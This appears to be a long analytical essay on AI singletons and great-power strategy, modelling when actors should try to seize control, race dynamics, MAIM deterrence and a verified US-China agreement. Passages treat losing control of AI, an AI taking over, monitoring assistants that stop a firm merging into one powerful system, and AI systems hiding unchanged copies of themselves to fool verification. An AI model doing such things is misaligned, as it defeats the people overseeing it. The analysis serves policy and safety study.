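The distribution of power inside a singleton matters too. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy new civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of the shared good, so without a bargain they all choose simulations. If they agree to fill every galaxy with the shared good, each person gets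 a million galaxies of it, which they value 1,000 times as much as one galaxy of simulations. A dictator with the same preferences who owned all million galaxies would have nobody to bargain with and would fill them all with simulations.

Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed but that governments should be able to tax people for shared goals, since everyone would rather let others pay. A democratic singleton would fit this description, while a personal dictatorship or a world of millions of tiny states would not. But the bargain in the example is worthwhile once more than 1,000 people take part, so several large democracies could do nearly as well as one world government. The result also depends on what people want. If everyone always spends a tenth of their wealth on shared goods, whatever the price, a dictator gives the same share of total wealth as a million citizens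 would.

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* also describes concentrated power as an obstacle to trade and compromise. It warns that independent groups might extort resources by threatening to create things that others find terrible, and might carry out some of those threats. A planner who worries most about such threats has more reason to want a singleton than one who mainly hopes for trade between people with different values.

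### When to attempt control

Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of control, A the value of the situation after a failed attempt, C the cost of trying and S the value of not trying. An actor should attempt control only if

pV + (1 − p)A − C > S.

All the values are the actor's own, so a dictator and a democratic government could reach opposite answers from the same facts. Three invented cases show how much depends on the assumptions:

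| Case | p | V | A | C | Value of trying | Value of not trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor would control its AI | 20% | 100 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
| Half of successes lose control of the AI | 20% | 50 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| The same, and a rival is likely to win anyway | 20% | 50 | 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 2 |

In the first case, the actor gives up a shared world worth 10 for a 20% chance of something ten times as good. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 − 8 = 16, which is more than 10, so the actor should try. The same is true for any chance of success above about 14%.

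The second case differs only in that half of the successful attempts end with the AI out of control and worth nothing to the actor. The average value of success falls to 50 and trying is worth 6, so the actor should leave things as they are. Trying stops being the better choice once the AI escapes in more than 30% of successes. A government could therefore be right about its chance of overtaking everyone else and still make a terrible decision because it overestimated its ability to control the AI.

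In the third case, a rival will probably dominate if the actor does nothing. Not trying is worth only 2, and failure 1. Trying is worth 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 1 − 8 = 2.8, which is less than half its value in the second case but still slightly better than not trying. If the chance of success were 18% instead of 20%, or the deduction for trying were 9 instead of 8, the actor should not try. Nobody can estimate these quantities that precisely, so such a small advantage is a weak reason to try to rule the world.

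The risk of defeat also limits how much an actor should sacrifice to create a singleton. If success were certain in the first case, the actor could sacrifice up to 90 and still gain. With a 20% chance of success, the limit is 14. An attempt may therefore not be worthwhile even if a singleton would be worth far more than the sacrifice.

The numbers also depend on one another. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of undermining liberal democracy. An actor that raises V because control would be so powerful therefore can't leave the other numbers unchanged. If a failed attempt in the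 first case led to a war that made A equal to −10, trying would be worth 4 instead of 16.

Estimates of S need similar care. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers how China would view American superintelligence. If the United States lost control of the system, the system could disempower both countries, which would be no better for China than American dominance. A country deciding whether to stay out therefore has no reason to be reassured by the chance that a rival will fail to control its AI.

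The actor might also find a way to make sharing more valuable. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that agents with different values can each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. In the first case, a compromise that raised the value of a shared world from 10 to 17 would make an attempt at control a mistake.

### If a singleton is likely by default

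When someone else is moving towards control through ordinary competition, the actor can do more than try to win or accept defeat. Hoffman suggests that it could impede the leader, speed up its own project, copy the leader's work, or persuade the leader to build an AI that serves the actor's goals.

One way to impede the leader is to close off a route to sudden power that any project could use. If the fastest route depends on taking over other people's computers, better cybersecurity would block it. Regulation could make an AI monopoly harder to build. An actor could also target the leading project itself by criticising it in public, hiring away its best researchers or, illegally, sabotaging it.

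A targeted approach works only if the actor can identify the leader early enough and the leader is well ahead of everyone else. The leading companies were so close in autumn 2026 that weakening one would mostly have moved another into first place. General barriers suit a close contest better because they apply to whoever is ahead.

Even successful interference may not prevent a singleton. Hoffman describes three possible effects. Other projects might catch up, which would solve the problem. The same project might still reach control, but later. Or the interference might block the fastest route to control, leaving a slower one as the fastest that remains. If that route is harder to detect, the interfering actor will have driven the dangerous work into secrecy and lost its chance to respond.

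Hoffman originally wrote that only the fastest feasible path to a singleton matters. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that slower paths become relevant if nobody takes the fast one or somebody blocks it, and Hoffman accepted the correction. An actor that wants to prevent a singleton therefore needs to plan for the next-fastest path before blocking the fastest.

Failed interference can do direct harm, because a threatened project may rush ahead and neglect safety. Suppose, in the third case above, that the actor can spend 2 on a measure with a 50% chance of restoring a shared world worth 10. If the measure fails, the rival still wins, an outcome worth 2 to the actor. The expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 4, which is better than either trying for control or doing nothing. But if the failed measure makes the rival careless and lowers the value of its victory to −3, the expected value is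 only 1.5, and doing nothing is better.

An actor that expects a singleton anyway might prefer to create it first by investing in an AI project. Hoffman notes that such an investment has the same effect as any other sudden gain in resources, so it could put the project ahead of its competitors. But it also adds another contender that might lose control of its AI, and it may fund discoveries that leak to the rival it was meant to beat.

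Copying the leader's work through espionage could shorten its lead enough to prevent a singleton, even if no one overtakes the leader. But it also gives dangerous technology to one more organisation, from which others might steal it. If the leader is improving quickly, the stolen methods may be too outdated to help much.

Persuasion is possible when the candidates are few and the actor knows who they are. Hoffman thinks efforts to interest AI researchers in safety largely fit this strategy. Persuasion can be worth trying even if it seldom works. Suppose trying it lowers the actor's payoff by 1, and success raises the value of the rival's victory to the actor from 2 to 52. Persuasion then beats doing nothing if it has more than a 2% chance of success.

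One aim of persuasion could be an AI that does not want to take over. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a system might value not seizing control of the world, and so would not do so even if it could. Hoffman agreed that this could change the outcome a lot, but thought it unlikely to happen except as a strong safety measure. Persuasion can fail even with a sincere leader, because the leader might be unable to keep a promise to build such a system, or successors might abandon the promise.

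### If a singleton needs extraordinary investment

If everyone else is chasing short-run profit, no one but the actor will invest in creating a singleton. Hoffman expects the actor to make that investment if it would be much better off controlling a singleton than sharing the world. An actor that prefers several independent powers has an easier task, because those powers will remain if it does nothing.

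Preventing others from investing is therefore a precaution in case someone else is planning ahead after all, or an ordinary project receives a huge windfall. An attempt might be visible from a company's finances, for example if it gave up profit by no longer selling its best system while buying more chips than ever. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, observe that training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which makes large projects easier to see, but they warn that this could change. If restrictions were so badly designed that only the largest company could afford to comply, they would remove its competitors and bring the default condition closer.

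For an actor that wants control, an American attempt could cost nearly $930 billion a year and still fail. Barnett and Scher list seven things that a project to establish American control of AI would have to do. It would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, and overcome any limits on hardware or software. It would also have to avoid building AI with harmful goals, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent an authoritarian takeover from within.

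If the project had an independent 80% chance of managing each of these, its chance of managing all seven would be 21%. The chances are probably not independent, since a project that avoids war may also have more time for safety, so the true figure could be higher. But 80% may be too high for some of them. Barnett and Scher rate the project's risks of war, loss of control and harmful lock-in (permanently bad values or government) as high, and only its risk of misuse as low. They would rather see countries jointly build the ability to halt dangerous AI development. Their ratings are judgements, and they start from the view that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe if development continues as it is.

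An unfinished attempt could leave its backer worse off than no attempt. A company that withdrew its products would lose customers and revenue to its rivals, and a government that lost interest after an election would have paid for data centres and research that other projects might then acquire. The backer might even help someone else gain the lead needed for control. A, the value after failure, should include these losses, though enthusiasts may be tempted to set it equal to the value of never having tried.

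### If a singleton is infeasible

An actor that cannot gain control no matter what it does should not try. With the numbers from the first case and no chance of success, an attempt is worth 5 − 8 = −3, compared with 10 for a shared world. Hoffman advises no special action in this case, though he says an actor might still build a large lead in AI for other reasons, such as prestige or benefits to the public.

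This advice can go wrong if the actor assumes that what is infeasible for itself is infeasible for everyone. A company that rightly decides control isn't worth the sacrifices should still watch for a dictator willing to make them.

The problems that Bostrom hoped a singleton would solve would also remain. Assadi estimates the risk that competition will determine the future by multiplying three probabilities: that there will be no world government, that there will be no strong coordination without one, and that there will be no strong defensive advantage without either. If a singleton is infeasible, the first is 100%. If the other two are, say, 60% and 50%, the risk is at least 30%. Assadi thinks that promoting coordination between independent powers may be more promising than promoting world government, partly because it carries less risk of global tyranny. An actor that gives up on a singleton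 may therefore still have good reason to spend heavily on treaties or defence.

### Whether safety work should differ

Hoffman suggested that the two outcomes might call for different safety measures. With a singleton, the ruling AI would need values compatible with human survival, and this might be the only problem that mattered. With several powerful AI systems, it might be more important to build institutions that gave them a continuing reason to cooperate with one another and with people.

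The AI researcher Jessica Taylor questioned this in a comment on 24 May 2016, arguing that a solution for either a single superintelligent system or several would work in both cases. A group with a large lead could use a method for making several systems cooperate with humans by building its AI out of many such systems and directing the whole towards human values. If people instead knew how to make one superintelligent system act for a human, they could give every person or group such a system, and these representatives would cooperate with one another.

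Hoffman replied the next day that this was plausible but not overwhelmingly likely. He compared AI systems to corporations, which do much more harm as monopolies or in collusion than when they compete. In his example, a few big AI systems or firms rent out weaker assistants, and elaborate monitoring makes these assistants less efficient. Any one firm could gain a lot by combining its resources into a single powerful system, but it doesn't because the other firms' assistants would notice and stop it. People in that world are safe because the firms check one another, and the same safeguards would not restrain a firm without rivals.

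Taylor's argument is stronger for technical methods than for institutions. A reliable way to make an AI follow its user's wishes would be valuable in either world. But AIs that loyally represent people don't guarantee peace, since those people may want incompatible things. Hoffman gives an example of the opposite problem, an arrangement that works among several powers but fails when one of them takes over.

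Taylor thought the distinction mattered to technical research mainly because it affected how efficient a safe system had to be. A group far ahead of everyone else would have time for a slow, roundabout plan, such as inventing nanotechnology and using it to run a copy of a human brain at high speed. In a close contest, others would already have put the same technology to more powerful uses. Hoffman agreed that a large lead allows time for the complicated manoeuvres that safety is likely to require.

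In Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Paul Christiano explains why the efficiency of safe AI matters so much when there are competitors. If unsafe AI were ten times as productive as safe AI, its share of influence could grow 30- to 1,000-fold in a decade, so even a few careless users would become a major problem. Christiano thinks society could probably cope with a 10% difference in efficiency but probably not with a tenfold one. A larger gap would be more tolerable in a very fast takeoff, he adds, because a leader with nobody close behind might accept taking ten weeks to gain control safely instead of one week unsafely.

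This gives a rough limit on how much slowness a leader can afford. If the fastest method takes T weeks and the nearest rival is L weeks behind, a method that takes k times as long finishes first only if kT < L + T, or

k < 1 + L/T.

With the six-week lead of late 2026 and a one-week takeover, a safe method must take less than seven times as long as the fastest one (k < 7). Christiano's tenfold penalty would be too slow, because a reckless rival would finish in week seven and the careful leader in week ten. If the fastest method took six months, the same lead would allow a safe method to take only 23% longer. The American lead over China of three to ten months would then allow a safe method to take 1.5 to 2.7 times as long as the fastest, but only if the United States combined its competing companies into one project.

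## Adjusting the strategy to rivals who also plan ahead

Two equally strong powers are each deciding whether to pay for an attempt to control the world, and each knows that the other is deciding too. *Paths to singleton* calls this stage "social foresight". Suppose each power values control at 100, a shared world at 70 and being ruled by the other at 0, and a serious attempt costs 35. An attempt succeeds if the rival stays out, and has an even chance if the rival tries too. Each power then faces these values:

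| | Rival stays out | Rival tries |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 70 | 0 |
| Try | 65 | 15 |

Both rivals would rather share power. But if either thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the other will try to take control, it does better by trying as well.

The investment condition can turn into a race. A planner that expects no competition compares control with shared prosperity, a difference of only 30 in this example, so it won't invest 35. If others may also try for control, it compares winning everything with losing everything, a difference of 100. Hoffman thinks the parties may end up putting all their resources into the race.

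### How one optimist starts a race

Suppose one of the two powers wrongly believes that an attempt would reduce its payoff by only 20. It expects 100 − 20 = 80 from trying alone, which is better than the 70 it gets if neither tries, so it tries. The other power thinks this is a mistake, but it now expects 0 if it holds back and 15 if it also tries, so it tries too. If the real reduction is 35, each ends up with an expected 15 instead of 70.

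Hoffman says that one optimist can start a race even if everyone else thinks the optimist is wrong. This is true if the optimist is wrong about how much success would take. If the others are confident that the attempt will fail however much goes into it, they can let it fail.

Secrecy makes a race more likely because each power also has to worry about projects it can't see. If ten secret projects are possible and each has an independent 3% chance of existing, the chance that at least one exists is 26%, just above the 25% in the example.

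Public calls for a race can also create suspicion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 3 U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and were not aiming for AGI. If he is right, the Chinese government is not racing for AGI, but an American crash programme might prompt it to start. Governments can change their aims, though, and Alibaba is already pursuing superintelligence.

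### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects the precautions that AI developers take. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

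Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high µ means skill matters more than taking risks.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win gains it s·e, the difference between succeeding itself and letting a rival succeed. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives

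s = µ/(e·n),

or full safety if this is more than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. The risk rises to 80% with five teams. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

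| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can see when a gamble is worthwhile. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks when they are weak. When every team's capability is known, the danger comes from close contests. If the leader is ahead by Δ and both teams have a probability s of avoiding disaster, the second team must reduce its own safety to s − Δ to overtake. It gains from doing so only if s − Δ > (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore keep its safety no higher than Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity (e = 1), that means an 80% risk of disaster.

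Adding teams always increases the danger when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, or when they know everyone's. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking a gamble. With µ = 10 and e = 1, for example, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

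The leading AI companies of late 2026 resembled teams that knew each other's capabilities, because public rankings showed how close they were. But they had customers, regulators and reputations, which the model leaves out. The model also limits how bad a disaster can be. At maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory, so a team that would otherwise lose the race loses nothing by risking one. Teams would have less reason to be reckless if the disaster were human extinction.

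Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, share technology or agree on common aims. They also see a case for keeping knowledge about capabilities private when enmity is high, but warn that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman accept the usual assumptions behind a race, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that states know this and put survival first. But they think such states should want to avoid a race.

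A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its ability to retaliate would have a reason to attack before the leader finished building superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons the rival might not attack, and find a problem with each. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing, and the leader has no need to race either. The leader might hide its project, but large data centres and their energy use are hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold back because it expects to win, but then the race is too close to leave any time for safety. Espionage could let the rival catch up, which would eliminate the lead, and a rival that couldn't steal the research would have more reason to attack.

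If the same assumptions hold, the AI is also harder to control. A decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in ability, since rivals could match a gradual one, and a rapid jump leaves little time to develop methods of control. The few people who controlled a successful American system would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the United States, so winning could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

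Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. To match their description, a state that races alone must get 2 and the state it leaves behind must get 0, though their table prints these two numbers the other way round. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

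10p > 2p + (1 − p),

or when p is above 11%. They therefore think that verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

The conclusion depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If that outcome is worth −20 instead of 0, a state needs to be 72% confident in its rival. Anyone who believes superintelligence would bring total military dominance has good reason to use −20.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI if it races. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese system to below 10%.

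Arms-control agreements are rare partly because inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying without learning so much that they threaten its security. Inspection works best when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and isn't part of the wider economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both requirements, since it would need the largest data centres. But they accept that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or to train such systems with much less computing power. A company might also reach superintelligence by improving a commercial product, and inspectors could not then easily tell the forbidden project from the permitted one.

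### When pausing serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or to pause. The winner has a 15% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it raced and none if it paused. The model allows losing control to be much worse than losing the race.

A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Losing control is worth −C to both states. The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys, including one of more than 2,700 researchers. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

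The capability gap between the states is Δ. If both make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(0.15/σ). With σ = 0.1 and no gap, that raises its chance from 50% to 82%.

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the expected values for two equally capable states are as follows:

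| A state's choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would gain from a mutual pause. The paper calls this Preemption. When C is 3, each state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races, so the result depends on trust. When C is 10, pausing is always better, which the paper calls Safe Harmony.

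Subversion, the remaining situation, needs a larger gap. The front-runner is likely to win anyway and prefers to pause, but the follower races because a gamble is its best chance of overtaking. The formulas give the following ranges of C for each situation:

| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | None | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | None | Above 4.3 |
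| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | None | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

In the formulas of Roussel and his co-authors, preemption covers the widest range of C when the gap between the states is about 0.13, where it lasts until C reaches 3.1. At that distance the follower already needs to gamble, while the front-runner still has reason to fear being overtaken. The formulas therefore don't quite support their claim that the temptation to race is greatest when the states are neck and neck.

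A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, perhaps because the winner shares the benefits, equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 also lowers the threshold to about 0.8. If racing carried a 5% risk of disaster instead of 15%, pausing would be harder, and C would have to reach 2.9.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried about losing control, so a pause may soon be in their interest. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries at that year's AI safety summit in Britain, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have since founded. This is weak evidence about C, because a government can pay for safety research and still be unwilling to give up a lead.

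The model also gives both states the same C and leaves out whether either can detect cheating. If one government thinks losing control would be ten times as bad as winning would be good, and the other thinks it would be only equally bad, the second will race. In the model, "pausing" means developing superintelligence slowly and safely, so one state still wins. A mutual pause would make a future singleton safer, but the states would need a further agreement to prevent one.

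### Deterring an attempt with the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can already deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. A state that saw a rival approaching a strategic monopoly could covertly disrupt the rival's training or physically damage its data centres, and the rival, knowing this, would not try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, let rivals see what happens inside their data centres, and build those centres far from cities.

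The threat doesn't have to be certain to work. In the first invented case for a lone actor, an attempt at control was worth 16 and not trying was worth 10. A failed attempt was worth 5, less the cost of 8, or −3. If q is the chance that a rival stops the attempt, the actor should stay out when

16(1 − q) − 3q < 10,

or when q is above 32%. But a rival has to notice the attempt, decide to act and then succeed. If it has an independent 70% chance of doing each, its overall chance of stopping the attempt is 34%, barely enough. With 65% for each, the chance is 27% and deterrence fails.

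The hardest part of using MAIM-style threats may be noticing when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares these threats with nuclear deterrence, which relies on radar to detect a launch. There may be no equally clear signal that AI is about to become decisive, and experts might disagree about whether it had reached that point. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence needs limits that states can monitor. A huge training run would be relatively easy to find and disrupt, but an improvement in software might not be.

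Barnett and Scher also find that security has to be strong enough to keep AI away from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects. This range is narrow, and a project trying to protect its models from theft would have a reason to make its security stronger than the range allows.

*Against racing to AGI* adds that the threat can't deter anyone unless everyone believes in it. A leader who has never heard of the doctrine, or doesn't think superintelligence is possible, may cross the line without expecting a response. Improvements in chips and algorithms would also probably make deterrence temporary. The paper argues that deterrence still has some value, because a delay gives researchers more time to solve safety problems, and an uncontrolled race also carries a risk of war. Deterrence is therefore better suited to gaining time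 for an agreement than to keeping the world divided among several powers indefinitely.

### Staying ahead of authoritarian states

Some people who fear an authoritarian singleton want democracies to keep the lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of governments like China's, because AI could make repression much more effective and change the balance of power. Anthropic considers computer chips the most important ingredient and supports limits on China's access to them. It would benefit commercially if those limits weakened its Chinese competitors.

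Others would use the lead to negotiate. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who would wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on the technology's spread. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of an "eternal 1991", in which democracies remain as dominant as they were when the Soviet Union collapsed.

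If the United States waited to make the offer, China would receive it when it had the most reason to attack. China would also have to trust a country that would soon be too strong to punish for breaking its word. An earlier agreement would be more credible because each side could still respond if the other cheated, but it would require the United States to give up part of its lead, or at least the hope of a decisive one.

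Democracies can lead in AI without racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish a general technological advantage from a project designed to dominate. A lead of several months could give American developers time to test their systems properly, if they used it for testing. But the top companies are only weeks apart, so none of them can slow down for long by itself without losing its place to another American company.

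### Keeping several powers without a treaty

Hoffman suggests that if one project seems likely to dominate, the others could join forces to suppress it. Some might want to keep the world divided, while others might hope to dominate it later themselves. The coalition must detect the danger early because its members need time to agree on a response and carry it out. If a leader needs a year to turn a breakthrough into control, and the coalition needs four months to notice and six to respond, the coalition finishes two months before the leader would gain control. If AI shortens the leader's task to six months, the same coalition finishes four months too late.

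Because weakening one project may simply move another into first place, the coalition would also need a rule that applied to its own members.

Projects that don't expect to win could instead share research, which might help them advance faster than outsiders. Suppose the leader makes 100 discoveries a year and each of three followers makes 60. If none of the followers' discoveries overlap, they have 180 between them. If all three make the same 40 discoveries and each makes 20 that the others don't, they have only 100, the same as the leader. Sharing therefore works best among projects that pursue different approaches.

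Each member also has a reason to keep its best discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Hoffman thinks a coalition could prevent a new race among its members by enforcing stronger sharing rules and regulating other resources, such as chips. Members would have to be able to check one another's research, and they would have to lose more from being expelled than they could gain from keeping a discovery secret.

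AI systems could also avoid the losses of a war by adopting a compromise goal, as in a negotiated surrender. Each system would have to verify that the other had changed its goal and had not hidden an unchanged copy of itself. People can't yet read an AI system's goals reliably enough to guarantee this. Systems that share a goal might count as a cooperative singleton, so a compromise would be more likely to preserve their different values than to keep them separate powers.

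Hoffman also mentions universal regulation, formal or informal, as a way to make every leading project more compatible with human values. Such regulation could remove the advantage of cutting corners in Armstrong's model, but only if regulators could inspect the projects with the most to gain from ignoring the rules.

### A verified agreement between the United States and China

*AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group directed by Kokotajlo, published it in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

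In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo described the main choices that an American president would face in the scenario:

| Plan | American policy |
|---|---|
| D | Race at full speed |
| C | Slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China |
| B | Slow down, and hold China back with export controls or sabotage |
| A | Agree with China to advance cautiously under verification |
| S | Agree to shut development down |

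The project recommends Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something closer to Plan S. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until AI could advance safely, but people could keep using existing applications.

#### How verification would work

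*Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two governments could enforce the deal without trusting each other. Only a few companies can design or manufacture advanced AI chips, so the governments would require them to sell only to licensed customers. The governments would find existing chips by looking for large data centres and tracing sales records, which the AI Futures Project estimates would locate 98.5% of the chips. Both countries would then move the chips to data centres open to each other's inspectors and monitor them with technology that would take another year or two to develop.

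Kokotajlo told Lawfare that data centres serving ordinary users would keep their customers' activity as private as it is now. Slow connections between the chips would make these centres very inefficient for training. New research and training would take place in separate centres that published everything they did. The published research would help several other companies and countries reach the frontier. In the scenario, the governments raise a common limit on AI capabilities and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people.

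A country could still hide the remaining 1.5% of chips. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. By that rule, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would be about seven times slower than one using all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, a secret project in the scenario would have less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win.

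A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China might sign and cheat anyway, because slowing the United States would be valuable even if its secret project never won. The published research would also help a covert project, although the group hopes to limit this by relying more on adding chips than on new algorithms.

#### If the agreement breaks down

The data centres that countries built during the agreement would make a later race much faster. Suppose that going from fully automated research to superintelligence would have taken 12 months when the deal began. If the world had 100 times as much computing power when it ended, Kokotajlo's rule implies that the same step would take little more than a month, which might leave both sides almost no time to notice or respond.

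Plan A therefore includes a fail-safe, "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the new data centres, leaving roughly the computing power that existed at the start. This would address a serious weakness of the plan. By the time of a collapse, research transparency would have produced more contenders and let each of them see how capable the others were. In Armstrong's model, that combination usually raises the danger once binding limits disappear.

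*Is it Actually a Deal?* points out another danger, that a country might use the fail-safe for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, such as crippling a rival whose economy depended more heavily on AI. The threat would then affect disputes over trade or territory too. Both governments would have to decide whether they preferred this definite danger to the less certain danger of a race.

#### Whether both governments would sign

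According to the same post, the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, an American regulator wants to ban a Chinese training method that Chinese regulators consider safe, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. But governments usually want an agreement to limit such bargaining, especially if failure could mean the destruction of much of their economies. One of the scenario's authors replied that even this arrangement would improve on the present situation and that the group would welcome a better one.

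China might also doubt that it needs a deal. The post estimates that the United States is about eight months ahead in AI models, but notes that China leads in electricity, industrial robots and many other parts of manufacturing. In reply, the author accepts that a confident China would have less reason to sign, though the United States would have more reason if it expected to fall behind.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't settle the question of relative power. China would welcome access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would be unlikely to accept those terms. A deal that kept the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. In terms of Roussel's model, both governments might want to pause but disagree about how large the gap between them should be during the pause.

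A deal might be easiest when both governments are unsure who would win. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies more seriously before it reaches an agreement with China. The scenario leaves most of this regulation until after the agreement, which he thinks may be a mistake. Domestic rules would let the government test its monitoring methods and show it was willing to accept limits, but they could also reduce the lead it was bargaining with.

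#### How long it would last

*Introducing Plan A* argues that the two governments should achieve what they want from the agreement within a decade or two, because it may not hold indefinitely. Treaties break down, as the New START nuclear agreement did when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. A longer deal also gives a hidden project more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let small, scattered computers train dangerous AI.

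The agreement would also have to cover factories. If the American economy grew at 150% a year and China's at 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage over China in ten years, even if both countries had equally good AI. The scenario therefore confines rapid AI-driven growth to special zones that both sides can monitor.

Under Plan A, governments would give AI systems final authority over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once researchers are confident that the systems share human values. Humans would still make everyday policy, but no government could start a nuclear war or break the agreement by force. If the AI systems enforced this together, the arrangement would come close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Plan A could therefore keep power divided in the 2030s and still end in a singleton that the main powers had agreed to create.

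## Acting when the condition is unknown

Nobody in late 2026 could be sure whether a six-week lead in AI would disappear with the next release or become lasting. Sytsma warns that a government can misjudge this either way. If it treats a passing lead as permanent, it may start an unnecessary race, because rivals will see its spending and respond. If it expects the follower to catch up and the lead is in fact permanent, it will wait, and may realise its mistake too late to respond.

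A government that waits too long can't undo a rival's victory. Racing can also do permanent harm, because a race can end in nuclear war or in an AI that nobody controls before the government calls it off.

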